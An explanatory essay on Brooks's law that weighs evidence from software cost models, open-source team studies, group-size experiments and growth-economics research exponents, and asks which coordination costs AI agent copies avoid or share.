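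Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering, argues in Communications of the ACM for replacing Brooks's law with the rule that spending more can shorten a project, but by no more than 25 percent. He relies on a survey of studies and cost models by Steve McConnell, a writer on software engineering. The results in the survey differ on how much extra a faster schedule costs, but they all support this rule. Meyer thinks Brooks's law only describes what happens under bad management.

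Meyer's limit is a different claim from Brooks's law, however. A project could finish 25 percent sooner with a larger team from the start and still lose time if the extra people arrived in the last month. Some of Meyer's evidence also comes from cost models that may have been fitted to similar data, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

The limit is also a percentage of an estimate, and estimates can be far off. When Abdel-Hamid entered DE-A's final size into the basic version of Boehm's cost model, the model gave 237 working days, but the project took 380. He warned that this comparison is misleading, because if NASA had started with an estimate of 237 days, its managers would have hired differently, which would have changed the project's cost and finishing date.

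### Late compared with what?

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, criticizes the everyday evidence for the law because nobody knows when a late project would have finished without the added people. He imagines a 12-month project whose team admits in month 11 that it will miss the date. The manager adds two people and promises the product for month 14. It comes out in month 16 with features missing, and the developers blame the manager for breaking Brooks's law. But McConnell cites a survey in which the average business software project overran its schedule by 120 percent. At that rate a 12-month project would take more than 26 months, so the month 14 date may have been impossible to meet whoever was on the team.

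On a poorly tracked project, a team may believe it is three weeks from the end and has no time to train anyone, when it actually has six months to go and newcomers could help a great deal. McConnell says most project teams think they are 90 percent complete for the last half of the project, so he advises managers of chaotic late projects to hire. He also calls Brooks's month of training absurdly conservative for a project that is only two months old.

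McConnell offers no measurements of training time, and his advice works only if the manager has underestimated the time remaining. He accepts that every project reaches a point after which adding people does harm, but he and Brooks disagree about how late that point comes. It probably depends on how well the team has documented and divided its work.

Brooks's law is hard to test from records of finished projects, because managers add people to projects that are already in trouble. McConnell cites a British study of projects that had exceeded their schedule or budget by more than 30 percent. About half of their managers had tried to regain control by adding staff. Anyone who compares projects that hired late with projects that didn't will therefore find more failures among those that hired, even if the new people helped.

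Researchers found signs of the same problem in nuclear power plants. *The Influence of Individual and Team Cognitive Ability on Operators' Task and Safety Performance* reports that operators in larger teams performed worse. But the larger teams also had slightly lower average scores for general mental ability, and once the researchers accounted for this, the effect of team size was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders of struggling teams may ask for more people regardless of ability, but this explanation is not established, since the correlation between size and ability was only −0.12. Differences in ability could also distort studies of software teams. Brooks notes that in Boehm's cost model the quality of the team matters four times as much as the next most important factor, so even a small difference in who joins large teams could hide the effect of their size.

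QSM, which sells software-estimation tools, found it hard to tell from its own project data whether adding staff to a late project makes it later. Large teams did not take notably longer than average. On small projects, heavy staffing kept delivery times at or below the industry average, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. On large projects, heavy staffing raised cost and lowered quality more than it affected delivery time. The cost result agrees with Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's, but comparing large and small teams doesn't show what happens when people join late.

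### Open-source teams

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders contribute. They record the author and date of every commit (a saved set of changes), so researchers can compare output with team size on a scale that would be impossible inside companies.

*How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that doubling the number of active developers typically multiplied output by 2.5. If output grows as a power of the number of developers, the exponent is about 1.3, and ten times as many developers would produce about 21 times as much. The pattern held for groups of five to a few hundred people. Projects differed widely, though, and in some, output grew slightly less than proportionally.

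Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, studied 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits by more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. They also mapped which developers had edited the same files. The fall in output appeared to be related to how quickly these connections multiplied, which is consistent with people losing time to coordination.

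Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, set out to explain why studies with similar methods and data disagreed. They assembled a larger collection of projects from the code-hosting site GitHub and used several measures of productivity. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which chose their study for replication, output per person fell with team size on every measure, whether they fitted a straight line or a curve.

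Small teams may behave differently. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study by Muric and colleagues of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Output grew faster than team size, but the effect weakened in teams of more than ten. The review also describes evidence that projects are more productive when a few developers do most of the work and others contribute occasionally, an arrangement that resembles Brooks's surgical team.

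### Why the same kind of data gives opposite answers

The findings differ partly because the researchers chose different projects. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), a reply to Scholtes and colleagues, points out that their 58 projects came from the 100 most popular on GitHub, had been active for more than a year and had more than 50 active developers. The rival sample was random, and the share of its projects with more than S contributors fell roughly as 1/S^1.4, so only about 4 percent of the projects with more than five contributors had more than 50. The two groups were mostly studying different kinds of project. A small project that is gaining its first committed developers may well speed up while a large, established one slows down.

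The period over which researchers count people matters just as much. Sornette and colleagues related output to the number of developers active at the time, while Scholtes and colleagues counted anyone who had contributed in roughly the previous ten months. Either choice can create a trend even if team size has no effect on anyone's work.

Open-source activity comes in bursts, so measuring it over short periods exaggerates the benefit of having more people. Suppose five developers make two commits each in a quiet week, and ten developers make four each in the week before a release. The number of developers doubles and output quadruples, from 10 commits to 40. But the release both drew in more developers and made each of them busier, so the extra people need not have made anyone more productive.

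Measuring over long periods exaggerates the drop in output per developer as teams grow, because it counts people who barely took part. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* notes that a core team may write up to 90 percent of a project's code, while others contribute only once. Suppose a core team of five makes 900 commits in a year, or 180 each. If 45 occasional contributors then add 100 commits between them, the average falls by almost 90 percent, to 20 per person, even though the core team works as fast as before and the project gets more done.

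Sornette and colleagues propose two mechanisms for their result. In the first, developers prompt one another's work: one adds a feature, another finds a fault in it, and a third rewrites a related part. These chains can grow longer as more people take part. In the second, contributions vary so much in size that a few of the largest dominate the total. A bigger group is more likely to include a very large contribution, so its average contribution tends to be higher even if nobody helps anyone else. Collaboration itself makes people more productive only under the first mechanism.

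Commit and line counts are poor measures of output. One programmer may save changes every hour and another once a week. Copying in someone else's code can add thousands of lines in a minute, while finding and fixing a serious fault may take a day and change only one line. The need to coordinate can even increase the number of commits, since developers who expect conflicts have a reason to make many small ones.

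Open-source contributors also choose their own projects and tasks. They may join a project because it is already doing well, so a large team may be a result of success rather than its cause. They can pick jobs that need little discussion and leave whenever they like. A company that moves ten programmers onto a late product gives them much less choice, and it usually can't wait for volunteers.

Even if output per developer falls as a team grows, the larger team can still finish sooner. If output per developer drops by 30 percent each time a team doubles, the team's total output still rises by 40 percent. According to *Oops!... I did it again*, Gote and colleagues concluded that Brooks's law applies to collaborative software development, but a decline in output per developer doesn't show that adding people delays a project.

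### Experiments on group size

Psychologists call the decline in output per person as a group grows the Ringelmann effect, after Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who in the 1880s measured how hard people pulled on a rope. Men pulling alone averaged about 85 kilograms. In groups of seven they averaged 65 kilograms each, and in groups of fourteen about 61. The groups of fourteen still pulled much harder in total, at roughly 860 kilograms compared with 455 for the groups of seven.

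The loss could come from poor coordination, because people don't pull at the same moment, or from reduced effort, because they don't try as hard when others share the work. To separate these causes, later experimenters created false groups, in which a participant worked alone but believed that others were taking part. Any fall in output must then come from reduced effort, because there is nobody to coordinate with.

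In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) used shouting to separate lost effort from poor coordination. People in real groups of six produced 36 percent as much sound per person as they did alone. Those who only believed that five others were shouting with them produced 74 percent. Lower effort therefore accounted for 26 of the 64 percentage points lost, and poor coordination for the other 38. The researchers called the loss of effort social loafing.

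Brooks's programmers lose time to training and discussion however hard they try, and his argument does not include social loafing. If people in large software teams also slack off, some of the decline in the open-source data, if it is real, comes from reduced effort rather than communication, and better interfaces or fewer meetings would not remove that part. Pulling and shouting are simple tasks with almost nothing to learn or divide, so the losses in programming are probably a different size.

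Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) used more realistic work in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*. They recruited 47 teams of one to 32 people online and gave them a crisis-mapping task, in which people turn reports from a disaster into a map of what happened where. The researchers set the team sizes, so struggling teams could not gain extra members as they do in companies.

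People in teams put in less effort than people working independently, partly because they moved to easier and less productive parts of the job. But they also collaborated more as their teams grew. On this task, at least, the gains outweighed the losses for groups of up to 32, and the largest teams did better than the same number of people working independently.

Crisis mapping is much easier to divide than building an operating system, since one person can place a flooded bridge on the map without knowing how someone else has recorded a damaged school. The participants also began a new task together, so none had to stop to train latecomers. The experiment is therefore evidence about the efficiency of large teams, but it does not test the strict form of Brooks's law.

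### When another engineer still helps

*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) is a case study of one engineer who worked with AI agents on an existing company product. It suggests that another engineer adds little when the requirements are clear, the design is settled and the first engineer already knows the product well. In these conditions, a newcomer often spends more time learning the project and coordinating than producing anything distinctive, and the agents already do much of what a junior colleague would do.

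This is the ramp-up burden Brooks described, with a smaller benefit to offset it. The evidence is thin because it comes from one case with no matching team for comparison. According to the study, more people are still valuable when the product's direction is uncertain and needs debate, when the first engineer would be guessing about an unfamiliar subject, when a mistake could do enough damage to require independent review, and when people must take turns keeping a system running for years.

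## Does research speed up in proportion to the number of researchers?

Unlike Brooks's programmers, who had a specification to follow, researchers are looking for something nobody has found yet. Economists who study growth usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery. Their estimates of the shortfall range from modest to severe, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right.

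### Why searching differs from building

A software manager can usually prevent duplicate work by assigning each module to one person, but researchers have no such list of parts to divide up. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) describes two ways they end up duplicating work, so that society pays twice for one discovery. Two people may discover the same improvement in inkjet printing without knowing about each other, or firms may race to be first with a more powerful computer chip.

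A second attempt still has some value when the first may fail. If two independent groups each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent. But once one group has published, the other's success adds little beyond confirmation.

Duplication gets worse as more researchers join a field. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising approaches and every researcher picks one at random. On average, ten researchers will try between nine and ten different approaches, 100 will try about 63, and 1,000 will try nearly all of them. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of approaches tried by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6. If the 100 researchers told one another their choices, they could cover all 100 approaches, but coordinating would take time. Firms racing for a patent also have good reason to keep their choices secret.

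Nobody knows in advance how best to divide the research, either. A laboratory director can assign 20 groups to 20 subproblems and learn from the first result that 15 of the subproblems no longer matter. Any surprising result can force the director to divide the work again, as a software manager must after adding people late, even if nobody has joined the research.

Experiments also depend on earlier ones, because each result determines which to run next. Suppose each experiment takes a month and has two possible results, each calling for a different follow-up. One team needs ten months to do ten experiments in a row. Three teams can halve the time by running two steps at once. One team runs the first experiment while the other two each run a possible follow-up, one of which will turn out to be useless. Running five steps at once cuts the ten months to two but takes 31 teams, and running all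 ten at once takes 1,023. This works only if the researchers know beforehand what they would do after every result. Adding researchers also can't shorten experiments with a fixed length, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

### The research production equation

Growth economists express the effect of crowding as a single exponent. In *Growth and Ideas*, Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses an equation of this form:

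rate of progress = ν × L^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and the rate of progress is how much researchers add to it in a year.
- L is the number of researchers, which Jones adjusts for their skill.
- ν is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ, the parallelization exponent, describes crowding at one moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it is below 1, progress less than doubles.
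- φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones.

Jones explains φ with two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries can help today's researchers, but if people find the easiest ideas first, the remaining ones are harder to find. The value of φ is positive when the first effect is stronger and negative when the second is.

If the number of researchers in a field suddenly grew a hundredfold, λ would determine how much faster the field advanced at first, and φ would determine how that pace changed as discoveries accumulated. With λ at 0.75, progress would at first be about 32 times as fast (100^0.75). With λ at 0.5, it would be 10 times as fast. With λ at 0.25, it would be only about 3 times as fast, so each researcher would contribute on average about 3 percent as much as before.

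Earlier models, such as Paul Romer's from 1990, in effect set both exponents to 1, which makes technology's annual percentage growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this, and modified Romer's model to fit. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) credits Jones's paper for the equation with adjustable exponents.

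In the US figures that Erdil and colleagues use, research input grew by 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, an almost thirtyfold increase. On Romer's assumptions, productivity growth should have risen by the same factor, but it averaged 1.41 percent a year over the whole period. *Growth Without Scale Effects* describes the same pattern across OECD countries, where research effort increased after the war while growth rates stagnated or fell. At least one of the exponents must therefore be below 1, but these facts don't show which.

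### How economists estimate λ

Nobody assigns researchers to fields at random, so economists have to infer λ from records of spending and growth. Jones and Williams did this by taking research spending to be 2.2 percent of output, productivity growth to be 1.25 percent a year, and the return on research to be 30 percent. On these figures, spending 1 percent more on research would cost 0.022 percent of output and add 0.0066 percentage points to growth. That increase is about 0.5 percent of the 1.25-point growth rate, so λ is about 0.5.

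They regarded this as a lower bound because they had deliberately chosen low values for spending and its return. However, the estimates of the return come from comparing industries. An industry with unusually good opportunities may both spend more on research and grow faster, which would make research look more effective than it is and raise the estimate of λ. Jones and Williams acknowledge that such problems can bias these estimates, and they ran their model with values of λ from zero to one.

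They also mention Kortum's patent-based estimate of about 0.2. They distrust it partly because patent counts showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century, even though research was expanding.

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of many studies and also found an average of around 0.2. At that value, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only 2.5 times as fast. Estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research by the labour that went into it, and lower when they used a country's population. They were also higher when economists used instrumental variables, a method meant to separate cause from correlation. Both patterns suggest that 0.2 may be too low for researchers themselves, although Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, which makes the average less trustworthy.

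Some of the values used for λ are assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 in its projections of technological progress, following an assumption by Nick Bloom and colleagues. Forecasters who treat AI agents as extra researchers have to choose λ from the same wide range.

Part of the disagreement comes from how economists count research input. A field that doubles its spending may push up researchers' wages and get less than twice as much research. It may also have to hire less able researchers. An economist who ignores this drop in ability will mistake its effects for crowding.

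An estimate based on total research spending also doesn't show what happens if a laboratory adds only people, because that spending includes extra equipment. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives computing its own exponent, separate from the one for scientists, and estimates that a cost-conscious computer vision laboratory would spend between 29 and 44 percent of its research budget on computing. Doubling the number of scientists without adding computers should therefore achieve less than doubling both.

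### Crowding or harder ideas?

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

If λ is 1, each doubling has become 18 times as hard. If λ is 0.25, 18 times as many researchers do only about twice as much effective research because of crowding, so each doubling has become only about twice as hard. The number of researchers and the pace of improvement are the same in both cases.

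The equation implies that when research input and technology both grow at steady rates, the growth rate of technology divided by that of research input equals λ/(1−φ). Economists can measure this ratio, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes measuring it for AI software. But a lower λ with a higher φ can give the same ratio, so a longer record of steady growth doesn't help separate the two.

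For the US economy the ratio is 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27. Each row of the following table pairs a value of λ with the φ that produces this ratio. It then shows what would happen if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold and then kept growing at its old rate. The last two columns compare the level of technology with what it would have been without the extra researchers.

| λ | φ | Speed of progress at first | Technology after ten years | Technology eventually |
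|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.7 | 100 times | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.75 | −1.7 | 32 times | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 3 times | 1.3 times | 3.5 times |

All four rows fit the historical growth rates equally well and give the same long-run result. They differ in how soon the benefit arrives, which matters to a manager who needs results quickly, and in why progress is hard. In the top row, past discoveries have made new ones much harder to find. In the bottom row, past discoveries help slightly, and the main problem is that researchers get in one another's way.

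Real growth isn't perfectly steady, so its irregularities could in principle be used to estimate λ. Erdil and colleagues tried this with the US data, but research input and productivity had risen together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for telling the exponents apart. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, which is consistent with almost any proposed value, including zero. They concluded that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all.

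A sudden change in research effort would be more informative, because λ affects progress immediately, while φ affects it only as discoveries accumulate. AI laboratories could make such changes deliberately. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes, among other things, giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

### Large and small research teams

λ describes a whole field, which might organize 1,000 researchers into ten teams of 100 or 200 teams of five. People on the same team have to coordinate, while separate teams are more likely to duplicate one another's work. Evidence about team size therefore bears on how a field should arrange its researchers, even though it doesn't measure λ.

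*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analyzes more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Large teams became more common in every area, while small teams and people working alone became rarer. Common explanations are that scientists have become more specialized, that communication has become easier, and that modern problems require several disciplines. If specialization is the reason, a team may need to grow just to bring together the knowledge one person used to have.

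Wu and colleagues found that smaller teams tended to disrupt science and technology with new ideas, while larger ones tended to develop existing ideas. To measure disruption, they looked at what later authors cited. If authors cite a paper but none of the works in its reference list, the paper has probably replaced those works as a starting point. If they cite it together with those works, it has probably built on them. The disruption score is

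D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later works that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. A paper with 60, 20 and 20 such citations scores 0.4. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

The difference appears even between teams of one and teams of ten, according to The Conversation. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, suggested there that small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans recommends funding many small and "largely disconnected" efforts. This would reduce coordination and allow more independent attempts at a breakthrough, but it would also duplicate more work.

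The disruption score is open to challenge because it depends heavily on reference lists. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, so missing data can make a paper look like a breakthrough. A longer list gives later authors more works to cite instead of the paper itself, which tends to raise c. If c in the example rose from 20 to 200, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.14, even though the paper's own citations hadn't changed. If large teams list more references, their papers will look less disruptive for that reason alone.

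The kind of work also affects team size. Scientists who want to refine a known technique on expensive equipment need many colleagues, while someone with an odd new idea may not be able to recruit any, so splitting a large team into small ones wouldn't necessarily make its members more original. The score also measures the kind of work a team produces rather than the amount, so the results don't show that large teams are slower.

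### Coordination, duplication and delay inside λ

Jones says λ may be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, which growth economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. In practice, an estimate of λ covers anything that makes an extra researcher less productive than the average one. The coordination overhead Brooks described, such as hours spent in meetings, is only part of this.

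If communication were instant and effortless, most of the coordination overhead would disappear, and so would much of the accidental duplication. Patent races would continue, because the rivals already know about each other, and the five-year trial would still take five years. None of the estimates of λ separates these losses, so a laboratory couldn't use even a reliable value to determine whether it needed better communication, a better way of assigning projects or faster experiments.

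When λ is above zero, the equation also implies that more researchers always mean faster progress, so it cannot represent the case Brooks described in which an extra person slows the work down. It sets no upper limit on the speedup either, although serial steps impose one. In a job that is 5 percent serial, Amdahl's law gives 100 workers a speedup of 16.8, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.61. With that λ, the equation predicts a speedup of about 69 for 1,000 workers, while Amdahl's law gives 19.6.

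Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models bottlenecks explicitly instead of relying on one exponent. In the model, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

The equation also leaves out ramp-up, since it treats every researcher as already trained. That matters little when research input grows by 5 percent a year, as it did in the US data, but it would matter much more if a field grew a hundredfold in a year, because each experienced researcher would have 99 newcomers to train.

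## Which of Brooks's costs do AI workers avoid?

Ramp-up is the cost that AI agents avoid most completely, because nobody has to train copies of a model one at a time. Using copies also reduces the effort of communicating and of dividing the work again, but adding more of them doesn't shorten serial steps. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes and propose the same ideas, which is less of a problem in human teams.

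### Copying a trained worker

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, points out that new copies of a model can start with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the same context (the text it is currently working from). If one agent has spent an hour reading a program, an engineer can copy it with everything it has read and have fifty agents that know the program equally well, which a manager can't do with a veteran programmer.

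This changes the result of Brooks's 12-man-month example. At the end of month two, 9 man-months of work remained, which the original three workers would have finished at month 5. If the two newcomers had been as useful as the veterans from their first day, the five would have finished at month 3.8, just before the original deadline. Even with 3 more man-months for re-dividing the work and testing, they would have finished at month 4.4. Adding the two would have delayed the project only if re-dividing and testing had taken more than 6 man-months.

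However, a copy knows only what the original has read, and a large project doesn't fit into one context. At ten tokens a line, a million-line program takes up ten million tokens, ten times the capacity of a one-million-token context window. An agent has to choose which parts to read, and it may miss a rule written elsewhere. In *The Mythical Agent-Month*, the programmer Wes McKinney reports that agents began to struggle with two of his projects at around 100,000 lines. He and his colleagues at the software company Posit have seen agents struggle much more with programs of over a million lines. These are one programmer's observations, and he expects that better models may soon make them look outdated.

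### Messages that are quick to send but still have to be read

Agents can exchange messages in seconds, so they spend much less time waiting for replies than people do. But reading each message uses tokens and takes up room in the recipient's context. Suppose 100 agents each send the others a 500-token progress note every hour. Each agent then reads 49,500 tokens an hour, and a context window of a million tokens fills up in about 20 hours, before the agent has read any code. With 1,000 agents, it fills up in about two hours. The agents can summarize old messages, but a summary may leave out a detail that matters later. Programmers on OS/360 had a similar problem with their 150 pages of daily changes.

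In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), agents tried to improve on the methods in five published AI papers. Their recurring failures included limited context and trouble coordinating parallel experiments. Most of the tests used GPT-5, and newer models are better, so such failures may now be less common.

Parnas's remedy of dividing programs into modules works for agents too. Jason Gorman, founder of the software training company Codemanship, recommends it partly because it keeps contexts small, according to SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026). An agent that needs to know only its own module and a few interfaces has little to read, even when many other agents are working. Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) also reports growing evidence that good modularity and descriptive names help language models as much as they help people.

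### Dividing the work again

An engineer can stop an agent, restart it from a saved state, or fork it, which means copying it with its context so that each copy continues on a different part of the job. One agent could study a problem, find a sensible way to divide it, and then fork into five, each with the reasons for the division in its context. If the division turns out badly, the engineer can go back to the saved state and try another. It's also practical to try two divisions side by side and keep the better one, which would be far too expensive with two teams of people.

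An engineer who redivides work among AI agents doesn't have to explain the change or retrain them, but the program is no easier to divide into separate tasks. The engineer also has to throw away whatever the agents built under the wrong division, and a thousand agents can build a great deal before anyone notices the mistake.

### Similar habits, separate decisions

Copies of one model write in a similar style, so their code may look more uniform than code from a hundred programmers. But conceptual integrity also depends on decisions that workers make during the project, and copies don't share the decisions each makes once they start working separately. One copy may record a missing date as a blank and another as a zero. Either choice is reasonable, but a module that reads both copies' records may fail. McKinney describes agent sessions that have no shared understanding of the system and produce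 contradictory plans, which people then have to reconcile.

Human programmers keep their ideas consistent partly through work that seems wasteful. Armin Ronacher, a programmer quoted in Willison (2026), gives the example of changing a colleague's storage code. Before agents, he usually had to read the code, ask the colleague questions and perhaps talk to another team. Much of this was waste, but people also learned from it whether they still agreed about how the system worked. If agents make the change without those conversations, a disagreement may stay hidden until something breaks.

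A written record of decisions, like the one Brooks wanted his architects to keep, would help if every agent read it. Reading it would also use context, and somebody would have to decide what to include. Brooks's ten-person surgical team may suit agents better than it suited people. One person, the surgeon, can make the design decisions while agents do the work of the other nine, so nobody has to spend a career as the surgeon's assistant.

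### More copies or a faster model

Extra copies of an AI worker don't shorten steps that must happen in order. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Experiments in AI research likewise include computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner.

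A faster model speeds up serial thinking. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that a system thinking 100 times as fast as a researcher could do a year of the researcher's thinking in a few days. It would still have to wait for tests and experiments whose speed doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 days. The agent could share 95 of them with copies. Another three are thinking that has to happen in order, and the last two are spent waiting for tests that also have to run in order. If coordination takes no time, the job takes this long:

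| Agents | Days |
|---|---|
| 1 at normal speed | 100 |
| 1,000 at normal speed | 5.1 |
| 1 at ten times the speed | 11.8 |
| 1,000 at ten times the speed | 2.3 |

Going from a thousand normal agents to a million would save less than a tenth of a day, while making the thousand agents ten times as fast would save almost three days. Tests would then take up nearly all the remaining time, so speeding up the agents further would barely help.

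### Copies that make the same mistakes

Averaging several people's estimates of a quantity partly cancels their errors if those errors are independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested whether this works for copies of a model. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer of 1,000 is off by two if the truth is 100,000. They then separated the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question from the part that varied between answers, which is the only part that averaging removes.

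For the typical model, the shared part accounted for 90.6 percent of the variation in error. If ρ is this share, N copies are worth as much as

N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.906, thirty copies are worth about 1.1. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7 percent. If the answers had been independent and centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

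Over three rounds, the agents saw one another's answers and revised their own. This made the answers 93 percent less spread out but left the shared error almost unchanged. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams of identical copies, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

These models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest ones. But better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. People share misconceptions too.

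How much shared errors matter depends on how a team chooses among its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, though some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. A team with a reliable verifier, an automatic check that scores a finished attempt, could have picked out the right answers that the majority outvoted.

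Two attempts at a task are less likely to share a mistake when there are more ways to get it wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write precise logical descriptions of what a program should do. When two attempts were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way about 25 percent of the time on one set of programming problems and 10 percent on another. Writing the two attempts in different formal languages reduced these rates to 22 and 6 percent.

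### Copies that have the same ideas

In research, copies that think alike duplicate one another's work. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 12 leading models read published papers and proposed new hypotheses. The scoring counted near-identical ideas as one. For materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Ten scientists who had read the same paper would also overlap, so these scores don't show that models are less varied than people.

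Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, did make that comparison. They gave the same data and question, whether immigration reduces support for social policy, to 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. They compared the results with those of 20 human teams across 174 choices of method. They measured the similarity of two analyses as the share of choices made in either that were made in both. The median similarity between pairs was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams, so only Codex's analyses were much more alike than the human teams' were. Claude Code still varied less than the human teams on some choices. Half its runs used the same narrow set of 13 countries, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

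Running more copies may make the overlap worse. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Moon and colleagues found that each additional AI-written essay added fewer new ideas to a collection than an additional human-written one, and that the gap widened as the collection grew. Research agents often check that an idea is new by comparing it with published work, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that this doesn't stop an agent from proposing what its copies are proposing. The copies could avoid this by sharing a list of what each is trying, though that would take some coordination.

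Training can also make ideas more varied. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that a small model's score for the range of its research approaches rose from 0.738 to 0.943 after training. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a model is far easier to change than a person's brain.

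### Has AI repealed the law?

In the Fortune article *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, Casado and Nagaraj (2026) argue that Brooks's Law no longer governs every software company. Martin Casado is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Abhishek Nagaraj is a business professor at Berkeley. They reason that a traditional software company could turn money into products only by hiring programmers, who then had to coordinate. A company building AI models can instead spend on computing and data, which improve the model without a large increase in staff. The model can then do work that customers would otherwise have needed traditional software for. According to Casado and Nagaraj's internal data, the larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other software and technology companies.

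An OpenAI team's experience supports their case more directly. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that three engineers directing agents produced about a million lines of code in five months and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes). They averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day, and throughput rose as the team grew to seven, whereas Brooks's argument might lead a manager to expect output per person to fall.

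But neither case involved rescuing a late project by adding workers. Revenue per employee depends on demand as well as productivity. The OpenAI team started with an empty repository, so it had no old code to learn. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their value. Brooks himself recommended small teams with powerful tools. A company that replaces hiring with computing avoids the problem his law describes, which is valuable but doesn't show that the law was wrong about large teams.

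Gorman objects that such results need no new explanation. A team of six using AI reportedly delivered more than a team of 26, but Gorman, quoted in a post by Nielsen, would have expected this "with or without AI". Six people have 15 possible lines of communication between them, while 26 people have 325. He adds that lines of communication grow in the same way when the team members are agents. But agents, like people, may communicate little if their tasks are well separated. Only experiments that vary the number of agents can show how much coordination they need.

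McKinney thinks Brooks's law still holds because writing code was never the hard part. Brooks distinguished the complexity of a problem from the complexity that tools and procedures add. Agents handle the added kind very well, but McKinney finds that they also create more of it, because they write long, defensive code and make every extra feature tempting. Later agents then have to work through that code. Deciding what to build and what to leave out is still difficult, and adding agents doesn't make it easier. McKinney admits that he may be trying to justify his own continued relevance.

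The two sides mostly describe different situations. Casado and Nagaraj describe a few people with a great deal of computing power, while Gorman and McKinney describe many agents changing one program. AI can let a company avoid hiring a large team, but a large team of agents can still have much to coordinate.

### The novelty bottleneck

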